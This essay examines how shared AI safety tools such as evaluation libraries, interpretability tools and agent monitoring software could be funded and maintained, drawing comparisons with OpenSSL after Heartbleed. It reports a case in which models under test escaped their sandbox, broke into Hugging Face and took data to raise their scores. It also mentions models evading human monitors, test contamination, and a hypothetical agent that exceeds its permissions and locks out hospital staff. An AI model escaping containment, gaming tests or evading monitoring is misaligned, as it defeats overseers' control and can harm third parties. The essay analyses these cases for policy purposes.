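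ROOST has two main tools, Osprey and Coop. Osprey helps a platform's staff detect and investigate abuse as it happens. The platform sends Osprey a stream of events, such as new accounts and posts, and staff write rules that pick out suspicious patterns. If hundreds of new accounts start posting the same link, for example, an investigator can find them and write a rule to catch the next ones. Coop organises the work of human moderators, who use it to review reported material and decide what to do.

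Platforms already use both tools. ROOST says Osprey processes more than 50 million events a day at organisations including the social network Bluesky. Kyodo, a platform run by a small team, uses Coop. ROOST also gathers free models from contributors such as Roblox and Mistral for classifying harmful material. In November 2026 it announced independent research into how accurately existing tools detect child sexual abuse material. Users of Inspect Evals had asked for similar checks on existing tools.

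It isn't clear who will pay for upkeep once the first grants run out. If ROOST spent $7 million a year, $28 million would last four years. In its review of 2025, ROOST (2025) offered to help organisations maintain the safety software they release, and said it wanted to make its own tools durable and widely used, but it named no future source of income. Its later announcements have mostly been about releases, partners and board members.

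ROOST also can't rely on membership fees, since it is, in François's words, "not a corporate membership organization". It could ask its founders for more money or sell support. Platforms that use Osprey every day also have a good reason to lend it engineers, because their own moderation would suffer if it stopped working.

ROOST's $28 million supports tools such as Osprey and Coop, which help platforms deal with what people post. It should not be counted as money for testing frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. Researchers use frameworks like Inspect to find out what a model can do, such as break into a computer network, often before its release. The two fields overlap a little, because some of the models ROOST distributes can screen a chatbot's conversations. But an institute can't use a filter that catches messages about suicide to find out whether a model could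 help someone make a biological weapon.

### How much money the field has

Donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety* by 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. By 2025 a single funder, Coefficient Giving, was giving over 40 times that amount. Coefficient used to be called Open Philanthropy, and most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

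Most of the figures below are estimates from public information. Some money also appears more than once, because funders give to each other.

| Funder | AI safety grants, 2025 | Expected, 2026 | Basis for the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 2025 covers published grants only; 2026 is a plan |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 2026 is twice the estimate for the first half of the year |
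| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Estimated from $130 million in announced grants and a plan to give $1 billion to all causes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 2026 is the middle of a planned range of $20–40 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million | 2026 is twice the amount for the first half of the year |

The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Its $250 million is the least certain of the large figures, because the foundation has to divide its giving among AI safety, medical research and other causes.

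Governments and companies pool money too. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund for research into making AI systems behave as intended. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of this. The first round funded 60 of more than 800 applications. Longview also manages a pooled fund, which supported 18 organisations in its first nine months. It offers its report on those grants to people considering donating more than $100,000, so outsiders can't easily tell how much went to shared tools.

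Far more money may be coming. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, as Stan reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). That projection covers all causes and was based on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public, which Anthropic has since done.

The same wealth could shrink quickly. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on a draft cited a 10% estimate from Anthropic's Claude and would have guessed higher. Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn also have a lot of money in AI. If so, a fall in AI shares could hurt several of the funders in the table at once, and a tool backed by three of them would be less secure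 than it looked.

### Why $50,000 can be hard to find

Inspect Evals got the $50,000 it needed in autumn 2025, but from individuals with small grantmaking budgets. Coefficient gave 8,000 times that amount to AI safety that year, so total funding was not the obstacle.

A shortage of people who can assess grants holds back AI safety funding. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) makes a quick, low-confidence estimate that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work full-time. While working at Coefficient, Hazell regularly saw promising proposals wait too long or get rejected because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year.

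Such a workload makes small requests unattractive. Someone awarding $30 million in 1,800 working hours averages about $16,700 an hour, which leaves three hours for a $50,000 request. That is hardly enough time to learn what an unfamiliar library does, talk to its users and judge how good its maintainers are. At the same rate, a request for a full year's budget for Inspect Evals, roughly $490,000, would have received about 29 hours. Asking for more money might have made it easier to get a large funder's attention.

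Hazell and 80,000 Hours both had reasons to stress the shortage, since they wanted to persuade readers to become grantmakers and Coefficient is 80,000 Hours' main funder. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Coefficient when it was called Open Philanthropy, gave a more mixed account. He agreed that difficulty in hiring technical grantmakers had held back its technical grants. But when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. More grantmakers would not help much if maintainers never send them good proposals.

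Funders also tend to look for new work. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invites founders to start ambitious projects on problems "that no one owns". Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for technical work is organized mainly by research area, such as adversarial machine learning and model transparency. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offered up to $50,000 per project, the amount Inspect Evals had needed, but in credits for the company's own service.

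None of this rules out paying for maintenance, but Open Philanthropy's support for Inspect Evals went to coordinating the volunteers who added new tests, not to maintaining existing ones. A funder can point to a new test as the result of its grant much more easily than to a wrong score that a maintainer prevented.

Short grants add to the difficulty. Manifund's 234 grants in 2025 averaged about $26,000, and a grant of that size would pay for the full Inspect Evals team for less than three weeks. Coefficient's published grants averaged nearly $1.8 million, enough for more than three and a half years. Small funders can act quickly, but a maintainer who depends on them has to keep stopping work to write applications.

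It was also unclear who should pay for Inspect Evals. The British government was already paying for the library, so a philanthropist could reasonably expect it to cover the whole cost, or worry that a donation would let it pay less. Other users could assume that the government's funding was enough.

### Sharing resources without grant applications

One proposal is to create a research commons, a shared stock of computing time, datasets and specialised models that a defined group of researchers could use without applying for grants. Researchers would spend less time on applications, and the few grantmakers would no longer have to judge every small project. Someone with an unusual idea could also try it before persuading a committee.

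The main objection is waste. If a funder gives away valuable computing time with little review, much of it may go to projects the funder would never have chosen. Supporters of a commons suggest limiting how much each person can use and what type of work qualifies, without judging each project's merits. This would reduce the waste, but somebody would have to decide what counts as safety research, which could be hard because some AI safety work also makes models more capable.

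Existing shared facilities keep some control over who uses them. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers researchers grants, office space and computing at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin. Researchers have to apply, and those who will work there in person get priority. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, also has a computing cluster.

Free computing would have helped Inspect Evals only a little, by allowing fuller checks of new tests. The library mainly needed more engineering time, which a commons that supplied only computers and data would not have provided.

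### Paying maintainers from a company fund

AI companies could pay the maintainers of shared safety tools from a common fund, as the Core Infrastructure Initiative did for OpenSSL. They can easily afford it, and they benefit from reliable tests. But they could also influence the tools that people use to judge their products. Even without demanding false results, they could fund only tests of dangers they already handle well.

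The AI Safety Fund began with some protection against this. Meridian ran it, and the advisory committee was to include independent experts alongside people from AI companies. Since Meridian closed, the fund has been run by the Forum, whose six board members all work for AI or cloud companies. The CII's funders also had direct control, but OpenSSL was not used to evaluate their products.

The fund's original rules also limited grants to research on models that companies had already deployed. This was practical, because outsiders usually can't get access to unreleased models, but it excluded the models that companies use only internally, which may be their most capable. Still, the published grants don't look designed to spare the companies. Apollo's project, for instance, looks for deception by frontier models.

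Mixing sources of money would reduce any one company's influence. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's funding, and a government institute runs the programme. Philanthropy is less independent than it seems. Coefficient funds Redwood Research, one of the organisations OpenAI brought in to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Stan argues that such outside scrutiny increasingly depends on the value of AI companies, because much of the next wave of donations is expected to come from their shares.

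### One organisation to look after the tools

A third approach is to give one organisation a long-term budget to own and maintain a set of shared tools, much as ROOST does for online safety. This would settle who is responsible for repairs and let maintainers plan beyond the next few months. The biggest risk is building tools that nobody uses, as happened with many of the packages Amazon helped to rewrite after Log4Shell. An organisation with guaranteed money can keep improving an unused tool for years before anyone admits it has failed.

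ROOST has reduced this risk by taking on software that companies had already built for their own needs. In 2025 it helped turn three proprietary products into open-source projects. The AI safety equivalent would be to fund tools that institutes already run, such as Inspect Evals, and to ask those institutes regularly whether they still need them. Download counts would be a poor substitute for asking, since a student's experiment and a government's safety test could each add one download.

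Meyers and Brackett found a weak link between funding and security practices, which suggests that guaranteed money also doesn't ensure good maintenance. A contract that pays for specific work, such as checking the 20 most-used tests every three months, would be easier to judge.

### A public list of projects that need money

A project called grantmaking.ai aims to help many donors find tools to fund, rather than choosing the tools itself. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a public database in which project teams report how much money they have left and experienced reviewers explain which projects they would support. The first funding round opened in June 2026 and offered $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000, which large funders often find too expensive to evaluate. If the round goes well, the team hopes to give out about $1 million a month.

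This could have helped Inspect Evals, because donors would have seen that a library used by two governments had only a few months' money left. Reviews from METR or UK AISI would also have spared each donor from investigating it separately. But the project's own team lists several possible downsides, including public ratings turning into a popularity contest, poor reviews, and applicants learning to game the system.

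Maintainers could do badly in such a contest, since few people outside the institutes that run the tests see their work. A donor could give more weight to reviewers who had used a tool, though some of those reviewers would work for organisations that could have paid for it themselves.

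## Which of OpenSSL's advantages AI safety tools share

OpenSSL didn't have to compete for donors' attention in April 2014, because Heartbleed had put it in the news and the companies with money to spare were already running its code. These advantages may help explain why it recovered while the time-keeping project NTP stayed short of money. The table lists six such conditions and gives a rough judgement of how well each holds for evaluation libraries, interpretability tools and software that monitors AI agents.

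| Condition | Evaluation libraries | Interpretability tools | Monitoring software |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault would hurt the funders | Partly | Hardly | Yes |
| The fault would lie in one identifiable project | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| A few salaries would make a large difference | Yes | Yes, for the software | Less clear |
| A neutral body could hold the money | Yes | Yes | Probably |
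| Engineers would know how to make the repair | Often | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Paying customers would remain afterwards | A few | Hardly any | Yes, for commercial products |

### Who would feel the fault

Six of the CII's first backers had just warned their own customers about Heartbleed, so they knew how neglect could hurt them. But companies' exposure to a flaw doesn't guarantee that the right project gets help. Log4Shell exposed a vast number of companies, yet by Groh's account Log4j didn't get adequate support until two years later.

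Companies that run AI agents are exposed to failures of monitoring. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes a July 2026 test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit vulnerable software. The models could reach only an internal service for downloading approved programs, but they found an unknown flaw in it, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them score higher on the test. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company carefully monitors agents on its internal coding platform, but that models under evaluation run on a separate system without monitoring by default. OpenAI now has a strong reason to pay for better monitoring, but it would probably build its own because the software has to connect to private systems.

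A faulty evaluation affects AI companies less evenly. If it makes a model look too dangerous, the developer loses time and sales and will want the mistake fixed. But a developer whose model looks safer than it is can release it earlier and may never learn of the mistake. The institutes that rely on the score have a more consistent reason to want it to be right. Arcadia Impact says people use the library's tests in high-stakes situations they weren't designed for, such as checks before a model's release. This shared dependence is the closest similarity to OpenSSL. A bug in an interpretability library mostly wastes researchers' time, and few people outside the field would notice.

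### Finding the project to fix

Being easy to identify helps a project get funding only if somebody also wants to pay for it. Anyone could identify OpenSSL as the source of Heartbleed on the day the bug was disclosed. XZ Utils was just as easy to identify ten years later, but none of the funding programmes that followed its backdoor specifically targeted it.

A wrong evaluation score could come from the scorer, the dataset, the Inspect framework or outside software. Since May 2026, people who write new tests have kept the code in their own repositories, so repairs may depend on a researcher who has moved on to other work. Interpretability libraries such as SAE Lens are easy to find, but when a researcher draws a wrong conclusion with one, the method may be at fault even though the code works correctly. A monitoring fault would often be in one company's private system, which leaves no shared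 project to fund.

A serious objection to the whole comparison is that AI companies also have private safety tools. In 2014 a bank and a search engine could be running the same OpenSSL code. An AI company with better private tests and monitors has less reason to maintain public ones, and the public ones may fall behind. The evidence is mixed. Anthropic gave Petri to Meridian Labs, and Apollo replaced its own framework with Inspect, so some organisations do prefer shared tools, but outsiders can't easily tell how much better the companies' private tools are.

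### What a few salaries would buy

OpenSSL's code improved substantially after the project went from about one full-time developer to four or five. *Heartbleed and XZ backdoor learnings*, a post on the personal blog Optimized by Otto, argues from OpenSSL and xz that moderate funding for maintenance can achieve a lot. NTP is a counterexample, because the CII paid for only part of its main developer's time and the project was still struggling when the contracts ended.

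Evaluation libraries meet this condition best. A year's pay for the three posts wanted for Inspect Evals would be roughly 0.1% of what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025. Arcadia valued the library's entire output under its UK AISI contracts up to September 2025 at about £110,000.

Shared upkeep also saves institutes from repeating each other's checks. Suppose five institutes each have an engineer spend two days checking each of 20 tests. Together they spend 200 days. One set of checks that they all trusted would take 40, saving 160 days, or most of a working year. Each institute would still want to run a few checks of its own, since five independent checks catch some mistakes that one would miss.

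Interpretability software is also cheap, as SAE Lens showed. But paying salaries doesn't give outside researchers access to the internal activity of closed models, so they would still do much of their work on models that anyone can download. A few engineers could maintain a common set of monitoring detectors, but each company would need its own staff to connect them and respond to alarms.

### Known repairs and unsolved research

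Heartbleed had a simple fix, and the rest of OpenSSL's recovery relied on familiar methods such as deleting old code and writing tests. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, proposes similar work on open-source code today. ReversingLabs reports that she wants people to map and test a billion lines by the end of 2028, "before they become the next Heartbleed or Log4j". Her plan includes paying maintainers and reviewers directly. It covers ordinary software, and engineers broadly know what repairing that involves.

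AI safety tools are only partly like this. In an afternoon, an engineer can fix a scorer that misses answers in bold type. It is much harder to show that a high score on a hacking test predicts what a model would do against a real company. Likewise, researchers can repair an interpretability library but still be unable to tell reliably from a model's internal activity whether the model is lying.

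Monitoring software shares OpenSSL's advantages only in part. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Booth that the July test environment wasn't truly sealed, because the models could connect to a download service, and that engineers know how to cut such connections. But the OpenAI employee thought it impossible to patch everything a creative AI might do. OpenAI's Astra model can sometimes evade human monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). More maintainers would make monitoring software more dependable, but it might still fail to catch a model that is trying to evade it.

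Public tests also wear out in a way that encryption code doesn't. If a test's questions and answers are online, a developer may train a model on them, perhaps by accident. Suppose a model can really answer 60% of a 200-question test, but 50 of the questions were in its training data and it gets all of those right. Its expected score is

$$\frac{50 + 0.6 \times 150}{200} = 70\%$$

If test questions leak into a model's training data, the model will look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge. On a test of good behaviour, it would look safer than it is, because it would have learned what the examiners wanted to see. Maintainers can publish the software and keep the questions secret, but then outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes. Maintainers also have to keep writing new questions, whereas the comparison missing from OpenSSL had to be added only once.

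### Holding the money and keeping customers

The Linux Foundation gave companies an easy way to pay for OpenSSL, though this wasn't strictly necessary because Marquess's foundation could already accept donations. A neutral body is more useful when funders want to help many projects at once. AWS, one of Alpha-Omega's backers, credits its 2025 grants with results including two serious fixes in Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, and better malware detection in Python's package collection.

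Neutral bodies can also fail. The non-profit that runs the CVE list of software vulnerabilities relied on the US government alone for funding. The Eclipse Foundation recalls that the list came within days of shutting down in 2025 when that funding nearly lapsed. AI safety already has suitable hosts, since Meridian Labs looks after Inspect and Petri, and Manifund passed the bridge grant to Inspect Evals. Tools for monitoring AI agents have no equally obvious host, though ROOST's work for online platforms is a reasonable model.

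Support contracts kept OpenSSL going after the grants ended. Alpha-Omega and Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency have lasted without support customers, but each depends on a few large funders. Inspect Evals had one good customer, UK AISI, which then bought less of the Inspect Evals staff's time.

External auditors may become new customers for AI safety tools. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire them by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Auditors will need tests, and some might pay maintainers for recently checked versions. However, the promise is voluntary, and the companies set no date for the auditors to finish. Companies that deploy agents can already buy commercial monitoring products, such as those from the Oslo start-up Embroidery, so money for monitoring may never reach a shared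 tool. Interpretability tools have the weakest prospects of finding paying customers, because most users of the public ones are researchers who rely on grants themselves.

### When companies pay for tools that judge them

The audit promise builds on an accord that the same six companies signed in September. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary too. An auditor has a reason to be lenient if its client can decline to hire it again. OpenSSL's maintainers had no such conflict, because IBM had nothing to gain from an encryption library biased in its favor.

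Honest maintainers can still end up with a biased test. Imagine that a library has 20 scoring mistakes, ten that make models look too dangerous and ten that make them look too safe. Companies look hard for the first kind and report eight of them, but report only two of the second. The maintainers fix all ten reported mistakes. The library now has two mistakes that exaggerate danger and eight that understate it, even though every repair was correct. Maintainers could reduce this bias by checking tests at random, including tests that nobody has complained about, but they would need money that doesn't depend on answering a funder's bug reports.

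Grant terms can protect researchers from more direct pressure. In November 2026, OpenAI committed $2 million to research on AI and children. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* reports that the research teams keep control of their conclusions and can publish negative findings. Similar terms would suit a maintainers' fund, although they wouldn't stop a company from declining to renew its funding.

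Philanthropists can pay instead, but there are few large ones. Redwood Research, for instance, runs on a $36 million grant, as Stan reported in September. Coefficient Giving has called for more donors, partly because its largest funding partner, Good Ventures, isn't well placed to support some organisations and areas.

Governments could also help pay. After Heartbleed, Scientific American's *Heartbleed Shows Government Must Lead on Internet Security* pointed out that governments often pay for public goods such as basic research, yet the US government hadn't offered OpenSSL even a few million dollars. Another advantage of government funding for evaluations is that governments don't sell the models. But a government may still want its country's AI companies to do well, and its budgets change, as Inspect Evals found. A mix of funders, none supplying most of the money, looks safest.

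### Antitrust limits on joint safety work

A joint fund also raises the question of whether rival AI companies may legally cooperate. US antitrust law makes some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, illegal whatever the motive. Courts judge most others by the "rule of reason", examining an agreement's effects on competition and the reasons for it.

On 18 September 2026, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the complaint relies largely on public statements from six days earlier, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown and leaders at the other companies expressed support. Amodei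 wanted the government to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one.

The suit concerns how fast companies develop their products. Sharing the cost of a test doesn't restrict what anyone sells, and companies have often shared such costs. Dell and HP both paid into the CII, and rival AI companies have already backed the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The legal risk would rise sharply if the funders also agreed not to release any model that scored above a certain level of danger, because that agreement would limit what reaches the market.

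The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), asked antitrust experts in November about agreements to slow AI development. Most opposed a special antitrust exemption but thought guidance from regulators would help. One suggested that a standard-setting organisation might deal with safety concerns under existing law, which is close to what a shared evaluation library would need. Another warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that hurt competition. A test so expensive that only the largest companies could run it would raise the same concern. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver implies.

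Fear of antitrust law can still deter companies from doing things it allows. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) includes joint testing and pooled resources among the activities at risk, and Lawfare notes that the perception of possible enforcement can be enough to deter companies. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, AI companies told Bloomberg that they were unsure what they could lawfully share through the Frontier Model Forum. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* says US regulators made matters worse in late 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

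Much of this evidence comes from people who want the law changed. The Just Security article is by people who helped shape a bill, introduced in July 2026, that would protect companies when they share information or help each other with serious AI security risks, provided they can prove they acted in good faith. The article is mainly about urgent contact between researchers at different companies, for which existing procedures are too slow or too formal. But a fund for shared software can wait a few months for a letter from the Justice Department, and its members would be signing a contract anyway.

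The politics are less favourable than the law. Senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The head of the Federal Trade Commission has questioned the AI companies' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*), and the Trump administration called their request for an exemption "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. A fund for testing tools would be wise to stay out of that dispute and keep discussion of release dates out of its meetings.

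### Would a "warning shot" bring investment?

People in AI safety use "warning shot" to mean a failure serious enough to cause alarm but limited enough to leave time to act. According to *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026), many researchers expect costly safety measures to become politically possible only after such incidents. *Preparing for a warning shot* makes a similar argument about pauses, limits on deployment and mandatory oversight. These predictions are about regulation, which governments can pass without anyone paying the people who maintain safety tools.

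Critics doubt that even the political effect is reliable. *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* argues that a disaster works as a warning only if people already understand what it would mean, so campaigners have to explain this beforehand. A comment under that post quotes the writer Gwern, who calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", so people can disagree about whether the same incident is a warning or a minor bug.

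Reactions to the July incident support Gwern's point. In ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called the incident a warning not to make models smarter. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, noted that the same abilities help defenders and that stories about dangerous models help OpenAI attract investors. Heartbleed left less room for interpretation because website operators could test whether their own servers were leaking.

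Others object to waiting. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of Soares's book, advises acting on the warnings people already have. It predicts that any early disaster will come from an AI much weaker than the ones its writers fear most, so tests bought in response might suit those weaker models rather than the more dangerous ones. *Warning shots* is more hopeful, arguing that concern has grown quickly since the start of 2026 and that no catastrophe is needed.

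*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model to argue that a scare alone won't slow a race between AI developers. A simplified version shows why. Let $W$ be a company's gain from finishing first and $S$ its gain from finishing second. Let $p$ be the chance that the first system causes a disaster, and $D$ what the disaster would cost the company, whoever caused it. The advantage of going first is

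$$(W - pD) - (S - pD) = W - S$$

A warning shot may convince the company that $D$ is larger than it thought, but $D$ has cancelled out. If the company believes its own system would be safer than its rival's, a larger $D$ even gives it more reason to hurry. Liability does change the result, because the advantage falls to $W - S - pF$ if whoever causes the disaster must also pay a penalty $F$. The model is about racing, but alarm similarly left each firm's incentives unchanged in the example of ten firms sharing a library.

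The response to the July incident is the best evidence so far. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to cyberdefence for essential services in the US, including AI tools, training and technical help, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI also delayed a model and paused training, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). There is little public sign of new money for shared evaluation tools. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* anticipated something like this, noting that a response may focus on society's resilience instead of prevention, and that crises favour policies that are ready. The antitrust bill fits the second point, because its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure and supporters had drafted a proposal the year before.

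### If a shared test missed a serious failure

Suppose a shared test gives an AI agent 200 tasks in which it could exceed its permissions. One model does so in 16, or 8%, but the scorer reads only one of two logs and counts three, or 1.5%. The developer has set a limit of 2%, so it releases the model in spring 2027. Two government institutes have run the same code and got similar results. That autumn, an agent using the model gives itself control of a hospital group's appointment system and locks out the staff for three days.

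Reporters would blame the developer first, and the developer would answer that two governments had agreed with its test result. Someone would have to go through the logs to find the real mistake. Laws in California and New York might not help because, according to Booth, they require disclosure only if an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If the institutes had kept their own logs, they could find the 13 missed cases within days. Some of the blame would then fall on a part-time maintainer, as it once did on OpenSSL's volunteers.

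The money could come quickly. If the six companies in the White House accord each gave $100,000 a year, as the CII's members did, they would raise $600,000 a year, more than the annual cost of a three-person team for Inspect Evals. They would have a reason to give, because a test they had all relied on would have lost its credibility. But each company might instead spend the money on its own monitoring and lawyers, while philanthropists waited for the companies to pay and the companies waited for the government. After July 2026 the largest sum went to cyberdefence, so I would expect a shared library to get a small part of the money.

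A funder would do better to pay two engineers to check the most widely used scorers against full logs and rescore old results than to buy a new test about hospitals, though the new test is the more obvious purchase and one the funder could announce. The engineers would know how to do this work and would probably find other mistakes, but they could not promise to catch a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

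By autumn 2030 the three-year pledges would be ending. OpenSSL eventually funded itself through support contracts, but the evaluation team could ask only a few public institutes, and perhaps some auditors, for money. It would also have more work left than OpenSSL did, because by then developers might have trained new models on the test's questions and on years of articles about the hospital failure. If one institute had agreed at the start to pay for a permanent post, someone would be writing replacement questions. Otherwise the job would probably fall to any of the original engineers who still had spare time for it.
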